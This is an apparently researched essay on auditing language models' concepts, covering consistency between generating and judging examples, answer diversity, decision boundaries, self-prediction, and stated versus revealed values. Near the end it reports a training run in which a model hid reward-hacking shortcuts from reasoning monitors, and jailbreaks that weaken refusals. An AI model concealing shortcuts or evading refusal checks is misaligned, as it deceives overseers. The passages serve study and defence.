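This correction doesn't catch a model that says yes to everything, which would score a perfect 1. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in a form that avoids this problem, in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They had noticed that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

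One solution is to ask the model for a wrong answer half of the time. A consistent model should then accept the answers it was asked to get right and reject the ones it was asked to get wrong. A model that accepts every answer agrees with itself only half of the time, so its corrected score is 0. The other solution is to show the model two texts in random order. For example, the model rewrites a sentence to be more humorous, then has to pick the funnier version.

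GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time across five tasks, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, was consistent 59.9% of the time across six. Corrected for chance, these scores are about 0.52 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. GPT-4's consistency also varied widely between tasks. It was 95.3% on trivia questions, but only 52.0% when the model had to write in the voice of someone whose beliefs conflicted with the assignment.

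In Li and colleagues' illustration of that task, a model has to write as an advocate of gun control about the benefits of the Second Amendment. It calls the right to bear arms critical. When asked who probably wrote this, it chooses an advocate of the Second Amendment over an advocate of gun control. That judgment is reasonable, because the model had failed to write as the advocate it was assigned.

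Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B further, using only pairs of answers that agreed with each other. After three rounds, its average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%, and on average it also got better at both answering and judging. But on one task, a puzzle about changing a single number in an equation, consistency rose from 82.4% after the first round to 97.0% after the third, while the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent while making mistakes in both answering and judging.

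### Models that can define what they can't use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, look at a related mismatch, between defining a concept and using it. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with nothing behind them. They start from how exams work for people. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognize one too, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that only a person with the right interpretation could answer correctly a keystone. If f is a model's interpretation of a concept and f\* is the right one, potemkin understanding means that

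f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f ≠ f\*

The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones that met extra conditions, and edit existing ones so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

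The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is scaled so that guessing gives 1, which means the models classified about 27% of examples wrongly. The other two are ordinary error rates.

One example concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly. It then had to fill in a missing word in a poem to follow the scheme, and it chose "soft" where the word had to rhyme with "out". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no. Someone who had read only the explanation would have expected a word like "shout". Someone who had seen only the completed poem might have concluded that GPT-4o counts "soft" and "out" as a rhyme, which is also wrong. The example was misleading in this case, while the definition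 and the later judgment were consistent with each other.

The failure rates for generating examples are harder to interpret, because a response could fail by breaking one of the extra conditions. In game theory, for instance, the model might have to invent a table of payoffs in which no number appears twice. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory request, while Claude 3.5 failed none of the requests about psychological biases. These results come from a single response per concept. Some of the classification errors are also debatable, since the examples of biases were Reddit posts that psychologists had labeled by majority vote.

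### Self-disagreement

Mancoridis and colleagues tested nine models on the models' own examples to find out whether they had consistent but mistaken concepts or no stable concepts. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged them in separate queries. Self-disagreement is twice the share of judgments that contradicted what the model had been asked to write, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than guessing. It equals 1 minus the corrected agreement. The table shows the seven models that also took the other tests.

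| Model | Self-disagreement | Classifying failures (1 = guessing) | Generating failures | Editing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

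GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, and DeepSeek-R1 on 2%. The model with the lowest score, 0.03, was o3-mini. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps may let them check an example before presenting it.

Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Claude 3.5 had one of the highest rates of self-disagreement but the fewest failures in generating and editing. Qwen2-VL rarely disagreed with itself, yet it failed most often at classifying and generating.

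In another test, after answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers in separate queries. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had deliberately planted a subtle error. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, counting every original answer they rejected and every planted error they missed. Reasoning models had no clear advantage. On the same doubled scale, o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3. Catching a subtle error is probably harder than recognizing an example that the model wrote to be clear.

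One case from this test shows the opposite problem to the rhyme. A Claude model asked itself how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered "third cousins" and later rejected that answer. The great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, so the model was wrong to reject it.

### Objections to the Potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they couldn't show that people who define these concepts correctly would apply them better than the models do. They did address part of this objection by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and its performance on further examples improved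 only modestly. They also print striking failures that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but these selected examples don't show how often people make similar errors.

People may be just as inconsistent about their own examples, which is a serious objection to the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. The objection matters less to an auditor, because if GPT-4o rejects a third of its own examples, they are unreliable evidence of its judgments whether or not people are equally inconsistent.

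The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. It halves them all, which gives 28% for classifying and 20% each for generating and editing. The objection is fair for classifying, because many readers would take 0.55 to mean that models are wrong more than half of the time. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classifying rates in that part of the study, so the correct figure for both generating and editing is 40%. The post is more positive about self-disagreement, which it describes as an interesting measure that deserves more research.

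### Examples and non-examples in newer models

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the approach to ten models and 491 concepts. They took questions from five benchmarks and had each model name the concept that a question depends on, such as Bayes' rule. They then ran up to 12 tests on each concept, for a total of 3,951 instances. Some tests involve examples or properties of the concept, some involve explanations, and others have the model rewrite a multiple-choice question and then answer it.

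Two of the tests come close to asking for a prototype. In one, the model writes a clear example of the concept, and in the other a clear non-example. The model must then confirm, in a separate query, that the example is valid or that the non-example is invalid. The prompts rule out standard textbook cases, so the model's texts are not quite the ideal cases an auditor would request, and agreement on ideal cases might be higher. The table shows corrected agreement for five of the models and the average for all ten. It also includes a third test, in which the model lists several examples and must later accept the whole list.

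| Model | Valid example | Invalid example | List of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.64 | −0.44 | 0.52 |
| All ten models | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Before the correction for chance, the models confirmed 94% of their examples and 83% of their non-examples. The gap is too large to be luck, and a general tendency to say yes can't explain it, because "yes" counts as agreement in both tests. The models therefore seem less reliable about what falls outside a concept than inside it.

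However, the wording of the question may be partly responsible. Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its non-examples, much worse than guessing. When asked whether a text is "an invalid example" of a concept, a model might answer no because it classifies the text as not an example at all. That answer would reflect the phrase "invalid example" rather than a disagreement about the concept. Asking "Is this an example?" about both kinds of text would avoid the problem.

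The low scores for lists are less worrying than they look, because the model will reject a list if it contains one bad item. If a model accepts each example 94% of the time and the judgments are independent, it will accept a list of four about 78% of the time, which is close to the observed 80%.

Some disagreement may arise because the model judges strictly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about 74% of its own lists of examples. In a test where it had to pair an example with a list of attributes, at least one of them false, it detected the mismatch every time. But it also rejected 61% of the lists in which every attribute was supposed to be true. An auditor could conclude that Sonnet applies a higher standard when judging than when writing, rather than that it lacks a stable concept.

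Mancoridis and Hitzig also repeated 200 instances five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for that instance, rising to 98.8% for valid examples. So when a model disagrees with itself, it usually does so repeatedly, and random variation explains little of the disagreement.

It is unclear whether newer models are more consistent. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5 on all three tests in the table, but each score comes from only about 30 instances, so these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the most recent models in the study, and there seem to be no published results from these tests for later models.

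Comparing the two studies is also difficult. GPT-4o disagreed with itself more than any other model in the 2025 study, but Mancoridis and Hitzig report that it agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests involving examples and properties. The later study used different concepts and excluded multiple-choice questions the model had answered wrongly. It also dropped the safeguard that Li and colleagues had introduced, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score on every test in the table. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree. A consistency score therefore applies to the particular concepts and questions tested and is not a fixed property of the model.

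### More consistent models made more medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether consistent models are safer to use. They took 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in simulated conversations with patients. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model focuses on anxiety and recommends emergency care only if other symptoms appear. For each model, the researchers measured how often it repeated such mistakes and how consistent it was on 49 related medical concepts, such as seizures and triage.

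Among models with similar scores on medical exam questions, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma. They estimated that each additional point of consistency adds 1.116 to the log-odds of repeating a mistake. By this estimate, if one model repeats 30% of the mistakes, a model whose consistency is 0.2 higher would repeat about 35%.

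The evidence for this pattern is weak. The analysis covers 440 combinations of model and concept, but the pattern comes from differences between only about nine models. Allowing for this, the result is only just significant (p = 0.036). It also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests. Without that test, the estimate falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.24).

In that test, the model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and must later recognize that the reasoning is incomplete. Oddly, models that pass this test leave out more safety warnings. One possible explanation is that some models give thorough explanations even when asked not to. They would fail the test because their reasoning is complete, and they might also leave out less when talking to patients. Another is that some models tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. They would look consistent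 because "yes" is usually the consistent answer, and they might also accept a patient's theory that chest tightness is just anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig don't claim that consistency causes mistakes.

The comparison within models matters more for someone auditing a single model. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, consistency no longer predicted mistakes (estimate 0.147, p = 0.66). If a model's judgments match its own examples for seizures but not for triage, that is no reason to expect it to make fewer mistakes about seizures than about triage. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link, but the study provides no evidence that the concept a model uses to write and judge examples is the one that guides its advice.

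### Which answer to believe

If a model repeatedly rejects its own examples, it isn't using a single rule to both produce and judge them, so the examples don't represent one stable concept. The disagreement doesn't reveal which answer is wrong. The example was wrong in the rhyme case, and the judgment was wrong in the cousins case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes the same distinction for factual questions. A model that names London as the capital of France has failed at generation, while one that rejects Paris, or accepts London when someone suggests it, has failed at verification. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, finds that the model that writes better answers is not always the better judge. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 judged answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

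Agreement is even harder to interpret, because a model can increase it by judging badly. Suppose that 70% of a model's examples are correct. If the model judges them perfectly, it accepts 70% and gets a corrected score of 0.4, but if it accepts everything, it gets 1. Asking the model for non-examples too, and then asking it the same question about both kinds, removes this advantage.

Comparing a model's examples with its own judgments doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes in both. Mancoridis and colleagues mention a person who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. A model with this belief would write 5-8-5 poems, accept them, and reject its own non-examples, so it would get a perfect score. That score wouldn't be evidence that the model knows what a haiku is. A poetry teacher would count the poems as a failure, but they are good prototypes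 for an auditor who wants to know the model's own rule, since the auditor can correctly predict from them that the model will reject a real haiku.

The test also works in only one direction, from what a model writes to what it accepts. A model that lists only chairs as furniture and accepts all of them would be perfectly consistent, whether or not it accepts bookshelves. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model may rarely give an answer it accepts because the answer is an unusual thing to say, just as people agree that a bookshelf is furniture but rarely name it as an example. The paper therefore adjusts for how common an answer is before comparing how readily a model produces it with how readily it accepts it. Without this adjustment, a model could seem inconsistent about bookshelves when it just mentions chairs more often.

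## Whether the examples cover the concept and mark its limits

If a language model names an oak as its example of a tree and doesn't change that answer, an auditor still doesn't know how varied the plants it classifies as trees are, or whether they include a banana plant. Asking for more examples in the same way mostly produces more oaks.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly every model answered each prompt eight times in separate conversations. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. For 28 of the prompts, one word made up at least 80% of the answers.

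People's answers vary more than the models'. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with US students who had listed category members around 2004, counting only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The table shows some individual answers.

| Answer | Models | Students' first answers |
|---|---|---|
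| Tree: oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit: orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation: doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country: United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The comparison is loose, because the students wrote long lists and the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow group, and they tended to name their own country, which there is no reason to expect of models. But the overall gap is large, and it remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) also finds that, in Italian, people and models differ in which examples they give most readily. Some of the models' examples were wrong, such as the calf as a kind of leg.

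A model's most common example is a poor guide to the range of its concept, because a model that never names an orange may still classify one as a fruit. Asking for a less typical example doesn't help much. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Small changes in wording can matter more. Diamonds were 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone".

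### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Word frequency alone doesn't explain the favorites. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named were potatoes. Parikh calculates that if models named things in proportion to word frequency, their usual favorites would make up 12% of the answers on average, rather than the 63% they did.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the repetition to the people who rate answers during training. A language model begins as a base model, which only continues text. Developers then tune it to answer questions, often with a reward model that has learned from human ratings. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters reward familiar text as well as good text:

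reward = usefulness + α · log p

where p is the probability that the base model gives the answer and α is the strength of the preference for familiarity. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a question had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure probability. This is good evidence that raters favor predictable text, but the reason may not be familiarity. Predictable text may also be clearer, and a correctness rating wouldn't reflect that.

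Even a mild preference can have a large effect. If several answers are equally useful, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to

p^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose that the base model names an oak 40% of the time, and a maple and a pine 30% each. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the tuned model names an oak about 77% of the time.

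But ratings can't be the whole explanation. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The base model gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, though part of the increase reflects the model learning to answer at all. The rate changed little in the later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers. The base models that Parikh examined already tended to rank the census's most common answer above other common answers, so tuning mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

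Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested something slightly different, whether a model can vary its answers when told to. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Parikh's model, got worse at following such instructions at every stage of tuning. Performance was also worse in a tuned version of Mistral whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no training on human ratings.

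### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. A tuned model may produce one joke far more often than any other, but the set of five jokes it is most likely to produce will contain some variety.

The coverage test used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state", and 100 answers per question from each of eight models. The table shows the average share of a question's valid answers that appeared at least once.

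| Request | Valid answers covered |
|---|---|
| One answer, in a new conversation each time | 10% |
| One more answer each time, in the same conversation | 51% |
| A list of 20 answers | 64% |
| A list of 20 answers with probabilities | 67% |

Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 times out of 100 when asked for one state at a time. With Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a list of answers with their probabilities, it named California 5 times and covered 20 states. Nearly all of the average improvement comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add only three points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. The probabilities seem to help more in creative writing. On poems, the average diversity score in *Verbalized Sampling* was 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for lists and 21.9 for lists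 with probabilities.

Verbalized Sampling recovers some of the base model's variety, but not necessarily the same answers in the same proportions. In a test on the open model Tulu 3 70B, preference training lowered the diversity score from 22.5 to 5.3, and Verbalized Sampling raised it to about 15, roughly two thirds of the base model's score.

Zhang and colleagues checked the proportions for one question, again about US states. They compared the stated probabilities with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, which stood in for the training data. The stated probabilities matched these frequencies much more closely than the answers to single requests or the plain lists did. But the plain lists contained each of the 50 states once, so they could not have matched an uneven distribution. The model may also have estimated how prominent each state is, as a person could,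 rather than its own probability of naming that state. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

Jang and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Across five simple distributions, GPT-4o's descriptions were off by an average of 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When it had to produce one answer per call, the error was at least 0.43 with every prompt they tried. These prompts stated the distribution, so describing it took little more than copying. But GPT-4o also did better at describing how Americans had answered 100 survey questions than at imitating the respondents one at a time, with an error of 0.22 against 0.46. So a model's description can be accurate about the world even when it doesn't match how the model itself behaves.

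An auditor can use a list to find varied candidates and then check whether the model accepts each one. To find out how often a deployed model names an oak, the auditor has to ask for a tree many times in separate conversations.

### Following a chain of choices

Another approach has the model choose between examples rather than produce them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, adapted a method that psychologists use with people. To find the colors that GPT-4 associates with a strawberry, they started from a random color, written as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness, and proposed another, usually a nearby one. GPT-4 chose which of the two matched a strawberry better, and its choice became the starting point for the next comparison. They ran four such chains of 500 steps for each of six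 objects.

The colors visited along the way represent the category if the model chooses in proportion to how well each color fits:

probability of choosing the new color = p(new) / (p(new) + p(old))

where p is how probable a color is for a strawberry. If a bright red is three times as probable as a dark red, GPT-4 should choose it 75% of the time. The other 25% matters, because it lets the chain spend some time among less typical colors.

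This method came closest to people's color categories for four of the six objects, ahead of asking for a color directly. The matches were still poor, with distances of 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Some of that distance is probably an artifact, because Zhu and colleagues divided the color space into 1,800 boxes and had only 500 choices per chain to fill them. Even a close match with people wouldn't show that the method had found GPT-4's own category.

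The assumption about proportional choices is the weak point, as Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge. If a model always chooses the better color, like the GPT-4o that answered A every time, the chain moves to the best strawberry red and stays there. Like activation maximization, it then finds a maximum, which makes the category look far narrower than it is.

Zhu and colleagues also showed GPT-4 random colors and asked whether each one matched the object. This is inefficient because most random colors are nothing like a strawberry's, but the rejected colors, together with the accepted ones, show roughly where the category ends.

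### Models misjudge their own boundaries

A model could save the auditor this work if it could accurately report where its own judgment changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using three tasks with few enough possible inputs to collect the model's prediction for every one. In the first, the model used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether the house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations). In the others, it used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations), and a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease (1,936).

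For each combination, the model then had to change the details so that it would have given the opposite answer. Mayne and colleagues looked up its prediction for the changed details, which it had made in a separate conversation. They also found the smallest change that would have worked, and calculated

overshoot = size of the model's change − size of the smallest change that works

The size of a change is the distance each feature moved, as a share of its range, averaged over all the features. Suppose a house has 2,500 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and adding one bedroom would be enough to change the prediction. Bedrooms range from one to five, so this change has a size of 1/4 divided by four features, or about 0.06. Changing the house to the largest one in the table has a size of 0.66. The overshoot is the difference, about 0.59, or 59% of the full span of the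 data.

OpenAI's o3 always succeeded when any change was allowed, but its changes were far larger than necessary. It succeeded only about 40% of the time when asked for the smallest change.

| o3's changes | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change: average overshoot | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Any change: exactly the smallest that works | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: average overshoot when successful | 2% | 1% | 2% |
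| Smallest change: exactly the smallest that works | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That house is a prototype of an expensive house, but it is nearly as uninformative about the concept's boundary as the extreme samples that strong guidance produces in image generators. It shows that o3 treats larger houses as more expensive, which is easy to guess.

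The other six models had similar problems. On the income data, the seven models succeeded 97% of the time on average when any change was allowed, but only 36% of the time when they had to find the smallest one. Explanations that propose too small a change are the more dangerous kind, because a doctor might tell a patient that lowering their blood pressure to 125 would change the model's prediction when it would not.

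Mayne and colleagues checked three possible causes of the failures. First, the boundary might shift with the wording of the question, but 91.4% of the failed changes by Llama 3.3 70B also failed under all 50 rewordings they tried. Second, the models might be bad at calculating distances. That could explain some of the weaker models' failures but not o3's, since o3 correctly picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. Third, the models might not try to predict their own answers. A version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly did so in 30 samples of its written reasoning, and treated the task as if it were about somebody else's classifier. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

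A model can overshoot only if there is a safe direction to err in, and there is none when the target is an exact number. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on tasks that included school math problems. The models had to revise each problem so that its answer became a specific number. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model got 26 when it solved that problem itself. Most models succeeded on less than 10% of the math problems.

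The success rate on math rose considerably when the earlier conversation remained in the model's context while it solved its revised problem. That conversation included the target number, which should have been irrelevant to the solution.

### Training models to predict themselves

Ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. Several groups have tried adding such training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 45.8% to 73.6%, on kinds of behavior the training didn't include. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on experiments that recorded whether an edit to a prompt changed the model's behavior. The models also got better at judging the effect of hints planted in questions, which the training hadn't covered. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating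 and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found improvements in three families of open models, with some transfer to new tasks.

It is less clear that these models learn to introspect. Zeng and colleagues say that their gains don't consistently amount to introspection. In *Strangers to Themselves*, part of the improvement on one set of hypothetical decisions occurred because training made the model behave more like other models, so its behavior was easier to guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds that, in the settings it studied, a simple classifier given only the input can match models' reports about themselves.

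An auditor cares more about whether a prediction is accurate than where it came from, and a model that is wrong about itself a quarter of the time is a weak substitute for running the experiment. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself, so the model can see the copy's answer instead of guessing how it would behave.

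### What to request instead of one ideal case

An auditor can do the same by asking for examples just inside and just outside the concept's boundary and testing each one. To study a model's concept of a tree, the auditor could start with a list of trees long enough to include palms as well as oaks. For each tree, the auditor would ask the model for the most similar plant that is not a tree and the least treelike plant that still is one. The auditor would then ask about each answer in a fresh conversation, using the same neutral question, "Is this a tree?"

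The model's labels will often be wrong, but the auditor can learn from a wrong label by testing it. If the model offers a banana plant as a near miss for "tree" and then classifies it as a tree, its concept is broader than the label implied. Pairs that differ in one respect are the most informative. If the model accepts a poem as a haiku but rejects it after the auditor adds one syllable, the syllable made the difference, which accepted haiku alone could not show.

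When a feature is numeric, the auditor can combine the two kinds of mistake that Mayne and colleagues found. Suppose a model's small change, to 2,500 square feet, doesn't make a house expensive, but 10,000 square feet does, with everything else unchanged. By testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining gap, the auditor can locate the boundary to within 500 square feet in four tests.

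This works only if the judgment changes once between the two extremes. A model might predict a high income for a 45-year-old but a low one for both a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old with the same education. An auditor who tested only ages 20 and 90 would find no boundary, so testing a few points in between is worthwhile even when both ends agree.

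## Asking what counts as a harmless answer

Developers train chat models to talk about harmlessness in approved ways, which they rarely do for a topic like trees. They reward a model for refusing dangerous requests and often for explaining those refusals in terms of safety. If an auditor then asks for an example of a harmless answer, the model can write one that fits how it learned to describe harmlessness. That example may be poor evidence of the rule the model follows when a user asks how much ibuprofen is too much.

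Checking the example in a fresh conversation doesn't solve this problem, because the model can apply the same learned description both times. The auditor has to compare the description with the model's decisions.

A training accident at Google shows how much a model's written reasoning can differ from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts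 that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track shortcuts closely, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took silently rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who looked only for words about cheating would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, words about cheating stayed about as frequent, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

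The parallel with harmlessness is only partial, because harmlessness training is supposed to improve both what a model writes about harm and what it does, whereas Google's accident put pressure on the words. But whenever training grades a model's words, the words can improve without its behavior improving.

### Stated values and choices

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when someone asks a general question, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions about detailed scenarios.

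*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares the values that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet state with those their actions imply. The models first chose between pairs of named values, with five different wordings of the question. They then chose actions in a set of dilemmas, and the researchers worked out which values those actions favored. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the direct questions but first in the dilemmas. Across all the values, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude.

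These figures are compatible with no relationship between what the models endorse and what they choose, so the negative correlation doesn't show that they do the opposite of what they endorse. With 16 values, the number in a later study, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 nearly one time in four. Either way, the stated rankings would not have helped anyone predict the choices.

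The choices were also more stable than the statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's choices in different contexts scored 0.762 and its statements under different wordings scored 0.550. For GPT-4o the scores were 0.692 and 0.629.

The size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. Most studies force the model to pick one of two options, even if it has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the rankings agree much better if models may give a neutral answer to the general questions, because this removes weak preferences from the comparison. If models may also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation falls to around zero or below. In the same study, giving models their own stated rankings before they chose did not reliably make their choices match those rankings when there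 were 16 values.

These choices are all answers to written dilemmas, where a model only has to name an action. Refusals are more direct evidence because refusing a request is the behavior the auditor wants to predict.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model's internal judgment of whether a request is harmful can differ from its decision to refuse. An auditor who asks a model which requests are harmful may therefore be unable to predict exactly which ones it will refuse. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which comes after some formatting tokens that end the user's turn.

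At the end of the request, the model's activity depended on whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that it answered produced similar activity to those it refused. Just before the reply, the activity depended on whether the model was about to refuse, so harmless requests that it wrongly refused produced similar activity to the harmful ones it refused.

The researchers then calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. They found the harmfulness direction by subtracting the model's average activity for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Adding either direction to the model's activity could make it refuse a harmless request. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No", and it still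 did with the refusal direction added, but it switched to "Certainly" with the harmfulness direction added.

The switch to "Certainly" is the more convincing result, because "No" is both the right answer about a cake and a typical word of refusal. When readers of their LessWrong post asked about this ambiguity, the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal. Their bomb example supports this. The model correctly replied "Certainly" when asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, but adding the refusal direction changed the reply to "No", which literally means that a bomb is harmless.

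Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. The detector was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that try to persuade the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model for detecting unsafe text. A model may answer a dangerous request even though its internal activity marks the request as harmful.

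In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Refusals can still depend on harm, because a harm signal in one layer can trigger a refusal in a later layer whatever the angle between them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The harm signal is clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late ones and nearly perpendicular to the harm signal throughout. The paper argues that this separation is how a model can detect harm about equally well in every language but refuse unevenly. An auditor who collects harmless answers in English may therefore learn little about refusals in other languages.

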